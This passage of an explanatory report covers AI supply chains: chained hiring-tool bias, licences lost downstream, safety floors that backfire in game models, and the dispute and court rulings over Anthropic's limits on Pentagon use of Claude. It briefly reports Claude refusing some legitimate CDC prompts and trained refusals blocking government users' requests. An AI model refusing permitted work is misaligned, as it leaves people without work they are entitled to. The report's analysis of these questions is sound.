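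Another proposal is to audit a whole class of models, since the preference for elite universities appeared in all of them. An investor would have learned from such an audit what kind of bias to expect, but would still have needed a new measurement, because the DeepSeek example shows that both the size of the bias and where it appears can change.

A firm can avoid most of these surprises by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model changes only when the firm decides. But the firm must then do the host's work, including filtering and monitoring, and it gets the developer's fixes only if it installs them.

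### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Hiring software is often a chain of products from several companies. A parser extracts facts from a CV, another program ranks the applicants, and the employer sets a cut-off. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that a parser may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking program and cut-off. Their paper reviews research and law rather than measuring a real system, but an invented example shows how this can happen.

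Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply with equally good qualifications. Before any deductions, each group has 20 people who score from 85 to 89, 20 from 90 to 94, and 20 at 95 or more. Ten of the men and 50 of the women have had a career break, and they are spread evenly across the scores. The parser records the breaks accurately, and the ranking program deducts five points from anyone who has had one.

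| Invented example | Cut-off at 85 | Cut-off at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited to interview | 58 | 38 |
| Women invited to interview | 50 | 30 |
| Women's rate as a share of men's | 86% | 79% |

A common American rule of thumb treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of discrimination. The system passes at a cut-off of 85 but fails at 90. The parser's maker can show that its dates are correct, and the ranking company can show that its program passed a test at 85. The employer raised the cut-off to 90 because it had too many applicants, and it didn't know about the deduction.

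The system would pass if the parser left out career breaks, if the ranking program ignored them, or if the employer kept the old cut-off. Each company's choice was therefore necessary for the failure, and more evidence about who did what would not single out one company.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and say that no single party could see enough to audit the combined system, even with everyone's full cooperation. That seems too strong, because an auditor could send matched applications through the whole system and find the difference in results without looking inside it. Finding a remedy is harder because it requires changing one part at a time, which needs the suppliers' help.

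New York City's law on automated hiring tools offers little protection here because it puts all its duties on employers, and suppliers can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the reports the law requires. A separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits of the complete system, continued monitoring, and rules that make suppliers disclose how they have tried to ensure fairness. Auditing the complete system would also expose shared blind spots.

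### Terms of use that get lost

A host can enforce its usage terms by cutting off a firm's access, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. With an open-weight model, the usage limits are in a licence and reach later users only if each firm passes them on.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main public collection of models, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms and released their work under a more permissive licence.

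Suppose a developer publishes a model on condition that nobody uses it for medical advice without a professional's review. A second firm fine-tunes it, and a third builds an application on the result and publishes the code under a licence with no such condition. A clinic that reads only the last licence would not learn of the original condition, though it may still bind somebody legally. The figure from Jewitt and colleagues does not measure how many people then used a model in a forbidden way, since most users of such an application may never have wanted to.

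Many models have licences that do not restrict how they are used. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face had a "responsible AI" licence, which restricts certain uses, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. Restrictions also differ between licences because developers add, remove and reword clauses. A firm that combines several models may have to work out which restrictions apply to the result. Software can help with this. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications. But the program can only correct the licence documents, and someone still has to check what the application does.

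### What needs testing again

Safeguards tend to last when they depend little on the part that changes. In the file-transfer example behind the end-to-end argument, the final check works on any network because it depends only on the file. The note-taking firm's dose checker is nearly as independent of the model, but it can fail if the model starts writing drug names differently. Safeguards in the model's weights depend on the model itself, so they remain when an application developer changes the screen layout or adds a button, but are lost if the firm switches to a model that lacks them.

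| Safeguard | If a firm downstream changes the product | If the developer or host changes the model or service |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Probably survives ordinary fine-tuning; researchers disagree about deliberate attacks; a search tool can supply what is missing | Lost if the new model's developer did not filter |
| Trained refusals | Usually survive small changes to the product; fine-tuning often weakens them | Test again with each version |
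| Host's filter | Survives a new system prompt; lost if the firm moves to another host | Can change without notice |
| System prompt | Test again when anyone adds instructions | Test again, since a new model may follow it differently |
| Separate program that checks doses or blocks actions | Survives most changes if the model can't bypass it | Mostly survives; check that it still recognises the model's output |
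| Fairness audit | Repeat after changes to prompts, cut-offs or users | Repeat with each version |
| Limits in a licence | Often lost | Check the new model's terms |

Retesting needs enough cases to reveal a change. Suppose an update doubles the share of notes with a wrong dose from 1% to 2%. In 100 test notes, the note-taking firm would expect one error before the update and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 notes it would expect 20 and 40, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. A small firm can't ask a doctor to check 2,000 notes after every update, but it could keep a set of recorded consultations with known doses and use a program to check the doses in the new notes against them. A person would still need to read a smaller sample to look for omissions and misleading summaries.

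The firm would run this test whenever it changed the system prompt or received notice of a new version. It should also run the test at regular intervals, because a host can change its filters or infrastructure without telling anyone.

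## How a rule on one layer changes effort at the others

If the law required the note-taking firm to run these tests and fix whatever they revealed, the model developer might spend less on preventing mistakes, because it would know that another firm had to catch them. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, and the meals might be no safer.

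*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical game to show that a modest safety rule for application developers can leave the finished product less safe than no rule at all.

### A game with two firms

The firms are G, which makes a general-purpose model, and D, a specialist that adapts it for one field. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one of them, both or neither. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, G invests in safety, and D sees the result and decides how much to add. A firm that takes part must meet any floor set for it. Either firm can stay out, but then both earn nothing.

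Their earnings are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

U_G and U_D are what G and D earn. β₀ is the level of safety when G hands over the model, and β₁ is the final level after D's work. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which G gets the share δ and D gets the rest. c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because the effort is squared, doubling it quadruples the cost.

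Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, as in Laufer and colleagues' examples, and the firms split revenue equally. D then receives 0.5 in revenue for each unit of safety it adds. The cost of each additional bit of safety starts near zero and rises, exceeding the extra revenue beyond 0.25, so D adds 0.25 whatever G has done. G faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

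| Floor on G | Floor on D | G contributes | D adds | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | About 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | About 0.05 | About 0.55 | 0.60 | About 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | About 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

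### Why the developer cuts its effort

A floor of 0.49 on D can make the product less safe, even though the firms were already reaching 0.50, because it changes what happens if G does less. Without the rule, D adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so every cut by G lowers safety and G's revenue. With the rule, D has to fill any gap up to 0.49. If G contributes nothing, it saves the 0.0625 it was spending and loses only 0.005 in revenue, because safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. D's contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.49, at almost four times the cost. D still takes part because it earns about 0.005, and it would earn nothing if it stayed out.

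With these numbers, any floor on D between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. The loss is largest just above 0.375, at about a quarter of the original safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, since G would lose more revenue than it would save by relying on the floor. A floor above 0.50 can't reduce safety, because D has to exceed the old level or leave the market.

At 0.60 the product does become safer, but G takes advantage of D in a different way, by contributing just enough to keep D from leaving while D earns nothing. A specialist in that position might well close, so the clinic could lose its scribe if the note-taking firm had to pay for one more audit.

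A floor on G alone has no such drawback for safety. When G must contribute 0.40, D still adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.65. G pays for the improvement while D collects half of the extra revenue, so model developers would probably resist such a rule and application developers would probably welcome it.

### Why two floors can help both firms

With floors of 0.50 on G and 1.00 on D, the product is twice as safe as it was without a rule, and both firms earn more. They would not reach this outcome without a regulator.

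Suppose G and D agree, without a rule, to contribute 0.50 each. G goes first. If it keeps its promise, D can earn 0.3125 by contributing only 0.25, instead of the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its own promise. That would leave G with 0.125, less than it earned before the agreement. G can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute 0.50. The floor on D prevents D from contributing less, and the floor on G prevents G from leaving most of the work to D. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

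They also prove that lower floors can work. For any split that gives both firms something, raising both floors above the unregulated levels by a small enough amount benefits both firms. In the example, floors of 0.26 on G and 0.52 on D raise each firm's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.1924, because each firm pays for 0.01 more safety but shares the revenue from 0.02 more.

A floor of 1.00 on D alone would also produce a safety level of 1.00 in this game. G would contribute about 0.29 and earn about 0.41, while D would earn nothing. Compared with this strict downstream floor, joint floors let D earn something and reach the same safety level with less total spending by the two firms. A contract requiring each firm to contribute 0.50 could achieve the same result if a court could verify the contributions. Laufer and colleagues consider only contracts that split the revenue and leave other kinds to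 future research.

### How general the result is

The main theorem covers every game of this form in which the firms share the revenue, however unevenly. In each game, at least one floor on D below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. The theorem does not imply that every weak floor does this, or that the loss of safety is large. In Laufer and colleagues' calculations, the range of harmful floors is wider when G keeps more of the revenue.

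The effect also persists when the firms can renegotiate the split after hearing about the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the 0.49 case, the firms choose the split that maximises their combined earnings. G's share rises from a half to about 88%, and G contributes 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety still falls to 0.49, and D earns nothing.

In a second version of the game, buyers also pay for performance, meaning how useful the product is. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on D still backfires if both firms would put some effort into both safety and performance without a rule. This condition holds as long as work on one does not make work on the other too expensive. In one set of calculations with a floor on D alone, G invested only in performance and left all the safety work to D.

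They also solved 49,686 numerical games with the two qualities, varying the floors and the revenue split. They compared three ways of bargaining over the split: maximising the firms' combined earnings, the product of their earnings, or the earnings of whichever firm earns less. Under all three, some pairs of floors reduced safety and others benefited both firms. The large number of games makes it unlikely that the effect depends on one particular choice of floors, but they all use the same equations with different inputs, so they are not evidence about real companies.

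### Which real safeguards fit

In the game, G's and D's work is interchangeable, which is roughly right for some safeguards. If the model often misspells drug names, the developer can train it on more medical text, or the note-taking firm can fine-tune it or check each name against a list. The developer can also reduce offensive language through training, or the firm can filter it. In these cases the developer could do less and leave the firm to make up for it.

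The note-taking firm can't provide some other safeguards itself. It can't remove dangerous virology from training data that the developer has already used, or compare its own traffic with that of other customers. If a regulator required such safeguards anyway, the firm would have to persuade the developer to do the work or give up the product. A downstream floor could then increase the developer's effort, if the developer cared enough about keeping the customer. One small note-taking firm probably couldn't persuade the developer, but all of the developer's business customers together might.

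Some safeguards work only when both firms contribute. For example, testing a new version of the model before doctors use it requires the developer to give notice and the note-taking firm to run the tests. If the developer stopped giving notice, more testing by the firm would be a poor substitute.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that D can only add to the safety it receives, though they acknowledge in a footnote that D could reduce it and leave that case for further study. Fine-tuning usually weakened refusals in Seth and colleagues' tests, so a specialist can make a model less safe while improving it for its customers. This weakens the case for regulating G alone, because in the example a floor of 0.40 on G produces a final level of 0.65 only if D never undoes any of G's work.

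When safety is treated as a single number, a gain in one kind of safety can hide a loss in another. An AI medical scribe could meet its minimum safety standard by checking doses more carefully while its underlying model became more willing to discuss lethal viruses, and a regulator that measured only dose errors would record an improvement.

### Buyers, inspectors and other customers

In the game, safer products earn more money. That is plausible for wrong doses, because clinics notice them and can change suppliers. It is much less plausible when a model helps someone attack strangers, since the victims are not customers and the buyers may never learn of the danger. If buyers paid nothing for safety and no other pressure existed, the firms in the game would invest nothing in it, so a weak rule could not reduce their voluntary effort. The backfiring result is therefore most relevant to everyday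 errors. It gives little reason to expect rules about catastrophic misuse to backfire, and the three American state laws on that subject apply to model developers anyway.

In their theorem, Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety and that penalties are high enough to make every firm comply. Suppose instead that G contributes nothing because it expects D to meet the floor of 0.49, but D then discovers that nobody is checking. D would add only its usual 0.25, so the product would be half as safe as it was without the rule. A downstream rule that looks strict but has few inspectors could therefore make products less safe than a rule that everyone knows is a formality.

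Nor does anyone in the game pay damages, which could discourage G from cutting back if some of the cost reached it.

A real model developer has thousands of customers. Laufer and colleagues mostly analyse one specialist, but their equations also work with more. Suppose G supplies a second firm, which makes legal software and has the same costs and revenue as the first. Without a rule, G contributes 0.50, because it now earns money from two products, and each product reaches 0.75. If a regulator sets a floor of 0.74 for the medical product only, G cuts its contribution to 0.25. The medical firm makes up the difference to bring its product to 0.74, but the legal product, which has no floor, falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

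By the same calculation, this worrying side effect may be small for a widely used model. If G had 20 such customers and the floor covered one of them, G would reduce its contribution by only a twentieth. A rule for medical scribes is therefore unlikely to change much about how a company trains a model that also serves programmers, lawyers and schools. A rule that covered most of the developer's customers would have a greater effect.

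### Later models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring. In its game, one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. Accidents cost the agency money. Extra safety training makes them rarer, though each additional training example helps less than the one before. The provider trains the model first, then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies can add their own training.

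A regulator's minimum safety requirement for the agencies changes nothing if they would have met it anyway. A stricter requirement makes them do more and never reduces the provider's investment. A minimum requirement for the provider can lead the agencies to do less, but total safety still doesn't fall.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the payment negotiation is probably an important part of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on the split before anyone invests, so G's share stays the same when D has to do more work. Tsoy's provider negotiates after it has trained the model, when an agency that still faces a lot of safety work will pay less, so the provider bears some of the cost of the work it leaves to the agency.

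Both arrangements exist. The note-taking firm probably pays a published price for each request, and that price won't fall if the firm has to hire another tester, so its situation is closer to Laufer and colleagues' game. A large software company that negotiates its own contract is closer to Tsoy's. Neither main analysis includes rival model developers, although a customer who could easily switch to one would give G another reason not to reduce its safety effort.

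Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety even when a rule doesn't backfire. Better training upstream benefits every agency, but the provider collects only part of the gain through its fees. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more for a safer model, but separate negotiations don't bring this about. Tsoy suggests that subsidising the provider might help, and that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the industry. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with each other. Strict floors reduce profits and might drive firms away from the technology. Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and the analysis deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

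Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study competition policy and subsidies instead of safety floors. Their game has one provider and two competing firms that pay it to fine-tune a model, and they judge each policy by how much consumers gain. Measures that strengthen price competition can make the firms spend less on fine-tuning, so consumers get a cheaper but worse product. These measures help consumers only when computing or data preparation costs are high, while subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Measures that strengthen competition on quality, such as action against false claims about AI products, always help consumers in the game, but they reduce the firms' profits and increase the provider's.

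This supports the broader point that a rule for one layer can affect prices and effort at another. Qian and colleagues treat the original model's quality as fixed, so their analysis can't show whether a model developer would cut its own safety work.

Real supply chains are also more complex than one provider and its customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes them as networks that include data suppliers, cloud companies and firms that fine-tune or monitor models for others. One system's output may become another's training data, and many of the parties are anonymous to each other. G might therefore not know whether any customer had a duty to fill the gap it left. That could make G more careful, or the gap could go unfilled. The paper does not model these choices mathematically, and there seems to be no formal game-theoretic model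 yet of safety floors in such networks.

### No measurements so far

None of these papers offers empirical evidence that a rule for application developers or deployers has changed how much a model developer invests in safety. The 2026 journal version of *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* describes its results as theoretical and warns against reading them as observations about current AI policy. Laufer writes in Fast Company that the paper's model does not measure any existing law or establish whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability.

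Existing laws would be hard to use as a test. New York City's rule on hiring software applies only downstream, but it requires an audit without setting a minimum level of fairness. The EU's AI Act will impose duties at both levels, so a change in developers' behaviour could come from either. A better test would be a new, well-enforced rule for one field, such as medical scribes. Researchers could run the same benchmarks on successive versions of a model, before and after the rule, and see whether its accuracy with drug names improved more slowly than accuracy in fields without a rule. They would also need to know what share of the developer's revenue came from medical customers, since the developer would have little reason to react if it were small.

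## Whether a few model developers should hold the power to refuse

In Laufer and colleagues' game, if either firm walks away, both earn nothing. A real model developer can drop one customer and keep thousands of others. Because there are few leading developers, they are easy to supervise, but each also has power over the firms downstream. How much power depends on how easily customers can switch to another developer.

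### How concentrated the supply is

Cen and colleagues built a supply-chain map by searching Google for news of partnerships and deals involving each of 36 starting companies, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then ran a language model over every page twice to list the relationships described there, such as one company supplying chips to another. They checked 50 of these relationships by hand, confirmed 45 in full, found an error in one, and could no longer check the sources of the other four.

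The map had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links after duplicate names were merged and organisations that appeared fewer than three times were dropped. The same relationship can be counted again in each month that someone writes about it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months.

| Company | Links of all main kinds | Supply links only | Partners in other clusters, for models |
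|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 426 | 177 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 275 | 93 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 331 | 71 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 311 | 213 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 236 | 168 |

Cen and colleagues use the last column to look for chokepoints. A program groups actors that deal mostly with one another into clusters, then counts each company's partners outside its own cluster. If a company with many such partners failed, the damage could spread widely. For models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the most outside partners. For chips and computing, Nvidia has 165 and the next company, AMD, has 48.

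This measure can't show whether the partners could manage without the company. A firm that buys from three developers is counted as a partner of all three, even though it depends less on each than a firm with a single supplier does.

The search also favours the 36 companies it started from, which include all five in the table. It used English, public documents and a San Francisco location, and about 80% of the links are each based on a single document. The map is therefore better evidence of which companies the press connects with many others than of their exact rank.

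Economists often measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. By this measure, the model-related links between companies that Cen and colleagues counted are about as concentrated as they would be among 28 equal firms. They warn that revenue would probably be more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If those figures are right, the market was about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms.

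It is less clear whether concentration is rising. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the busiest tenth of companies hold a growing share of the links. But the equivalent number of equal firms, which goes up when concentration falls, has also risen.

### Two limits on Claude

The best-documented refusal by a model developer is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects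 and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

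Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and host Claude for other customers. If the government had enforced Hegseth's words literally, a British clinic whose note-taking software runs on Claude might have lost it because of a dispute about American weapons.

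### Who may set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how to use force within the law. A commander can't wait mid-operation while a supplier interprets its contract. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a particular operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but by then officials had reason to wonder how it would respond to future ones. A wider worry is that if all the leading developers adopted the same limits, they would have made a rule that no legislature had voted for.

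Anthropic argues that a developer knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This offer answers much of the worry about a private veto, since a supplier that declines one kind of work doesn't stop the customer from hiring another. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

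On these facts the Pentagon was entitled to choose any supplier it liked, and Lin agreed. It is much harder to see why Anthropic should lose its other customers over a contract disagreement.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while its revenue in February was running at $14 billion a year. A start-up that depended on one large customer would have been in a much weaker position to refuse, even if its engineers objected to autonomous weapons.

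### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon made its designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down the designation under one of those laws, along with Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand.

Lin also rejected the claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war. Once a copy is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. The company would have to train a new model to alter Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test that model before using it. The government had by then backed away from its argument about secret access and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

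On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found a risk without relying on secret access. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery, and these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Katsas thought that this, together with the question about the military operation, gave the Pentagon ample reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. He also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than punished it for its opinions.

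The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different laws. The law Lin considered covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The one Katsas considered is much broader, covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Lin was also mostly concerned with what Anthropic could do after delivery, and Katsas with what it had done before delivery.

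Katsas's reasoning complicates the case for placing safety duties on the developer. People who make that case value trained refusals because they stay in the model whoever is using it, but a government buyer can see the same persistence as a supplier's hidden veto. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

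Other leading developers also train their models to refuse, so the ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic. The law restrains agencies somewhat by requiring the head of an agency to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, nevertheless describes the decision as increasing uncertainty for contractors. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

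On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

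### An export order that cut off every customer

In June 2026 the American government used its power over Anthropic, a model developer, to restrict who could use two of the company's models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure, and Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the Department of Commerce ordered it to keep both from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". In response, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored the models.

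The Congressional Research Service does not explain why Anthropic cut off its American customers too. Most likely, Anthropic couldn't separate them from the rest, because a host knows which company is paying but rarely knows the nationality of the person typing. The order concerned individual users but was applied at a layer that can't identify them, so it affected all users.

The order lasted 18 days and came only three days after application developers could start building on the new models, so most developers probably lost little. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software lost a defensive tool. The same order against a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would have done far more damage. Fable 5 also came back in July with a new safety filter, so a firm that had tested it in June would have needed to test it again.

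Some analysts defended the controls as a way to keep the Chinese government from getting Mythos. Others objected that outsiders could not follow how the department had reached or reversed its decision. The episode reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology. Good conduct would not have protected the English clinic from the cut-off, and neither the clinic nor the note-taking firm would have had a say in the policy.

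### When a lower layer can only disconnect

Internet companies had to decide whether to refuse customers long before model developers did. Cloudflare protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, and without such protection, attackers can easily force a controversial site offline. In August 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had mocked a woman killed while protesting against a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to do it, and added that "no one should have that power."

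Prince's worry proved practical as well as philosophical. In 2019, Cloudflare withdrew service from the forum 8chan after a mass shooting whose suspected perpetrator had posted there. The company later reported that authoritarian governments had responded to this decision and the earlier one by pressing it to drop human rights organisations, sometimes quoting its own explanations as arguments for doing so.

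Cloudflare also had cruder options than the people who ran the site, who could edit a post or discipline its author. It could only protect the whole site or stop protecting it, including anything harmless on it. Companies that register domain names have much the same choice.

A model developer has more options than Cloudflare. It can retrain the model to refuse one kind of request, and a host can block a single answer while letting the next through, so the model layer is a better place for a narrow safeguard than Cloudflare's layer. But these controls work only for harms that show up in a request or an answer. They are no help in deciding whether a customer should run a surveillance programme at all. On the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic had no way to enforce its usage terms, so, like Cloudflare, it could do little more than choose whether to supply the customer.

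### Failures that spread without anyone refusing

Customers can lose a shared model by accident too. On 10 June 2025 a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and its API for much of the day, and products built on the API had trouble at the same time. A firm can prepare by keeping a second supplier ready, but both suppliers may depend on the same infrastructure company. When Cloudflare had a major failure on 18 November 2025, people had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude.

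Different models can also give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies made them.

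The note-taking firm could have two models draft each note and ask the doctor to look again wherever they disagree, but this would miss an error if both models turned nebivolol into the same wrong drug. Multiple-choice tests are very different from noisy consultations, so the 60% figure doesn't apply directly, but it is still a reason to doubt that three large developers provide three independent judgements. Adding a supplier protects a customer better against a refusal than against a mistake the suppliers share.

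### Limits on the power to refuse

Most proposals for restraining this power leave it with developers but change how they may use it. These proposals fit some of the four views of who should act better than others.

| Limit | View it mainly serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawing a model | Controls in the application, because the firm needs time to test a replacement | A dangerous customer gets time too |
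| Written reasons | Neutral infrastructure, because reasons help to expose commercial excuses | Detailed reasons can teach attackers what to avoid |
| Appeal to someone outside the company | Neutral infrastructure and divided duties | The reviewer may need to read private requests |
| Easier switching between models | Neutral infrastructure and controls in the application | A customer banned for misuse can switch as well |
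| Public rules on forbidden uses | Developer duties for extreme dangers; neutral infrastructure for other lawful uses | Legislatures are slow |

How much notice is fair depends partly on how long the customer needs to switch to another model. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week before withdrawing most of the company's direct supply of Claude. A 2019 European regulation required online marketplaces, in ordinary cases, to give traders 30 days' notice, with reasons, before closing their accounts. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The note-taking firm has far fewer people than the Pentagon to make such a change, though its system is also much smaller.

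Emergencies need a different rule, and the law that Katsas applied contains one. An agency must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but if national security is urgently at stake, it can act first and hear the supplier as soon as practicable afterwards. A host could likewise suspend a suspicious account first and hear from the account holder afterwards. The weak point is who decides what counts as urgent. The Pentagon relied on urgency to exclude Anthropic at once, yet wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. Katsas accepted a hearing after the decision. Lin, applying the Constitution to the other designation, found no urgency that could justify skipping a hearing beforehand. An exception for emergencies should probably lapse unless the company using it can soon show an outsider what the emergency was.

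When the government refused to deal with Anthropic, the company could demand reasons and challenge them before federal judges, because the American Constitution limits what the government may do. Anthropic's own customers generally lack that recourse against Anthropic, because the Constitution doesn't limit what it may do to Windsurf or the note-taking firm. They would usually have to rely on a contract that the developer had written. A right to appeal would narrow that gap without burdening honest developers much, since they could still refuse whenever they had a good reason.

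Being able to switch to another developer's model makes a wrong refusal less serious. Government buyers and hospitals could require their suppliers to keep a second model tested and ready. But switching also makes refusals less effective. If one developer refuses to help somebody with a dangerous virus and another agrees, the first refusal has achieved little. Every developer needs to refuse such requests, and a public rule is the surest way to make that happen.

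When people disagree about a lawful use, it is better if developers can make different choices, so that a company can follow its conscience without deciding the matter for the whole country. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance fall partly into both groups, which helps explain why neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon was a satisfactory judge. Congress could set limits on both uses. Suppliers would then have less reason to write their own limits into contracts, and agreeing to "all lawful uses" would be less alarming.

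## Who is liable when harm passes through several layers

Limits on a developer's power to refuse customers protect the note-taking firm, but they don't help a patient already injured by a faulty note. In the nebivolol example, the draft raised the patient's dose instead of lowering it. Suppose he then fainted on the stairs, broke his hip, and can no longer work as a roofer. He wants compensation, and at least five parties had some part in the note.

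The patient's lawyer would consider three kinds of claim. Negligence requires that somebody was careless. Product liability requires a defect in the product, whether or not anyone was careless. A contract claim requires a promise, and the patient probably has no contract with the firms that made the scribe. Contracts between the firms mostly determine which of them bears the cost once somebody has paid him.

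### Proving that somebody was careless

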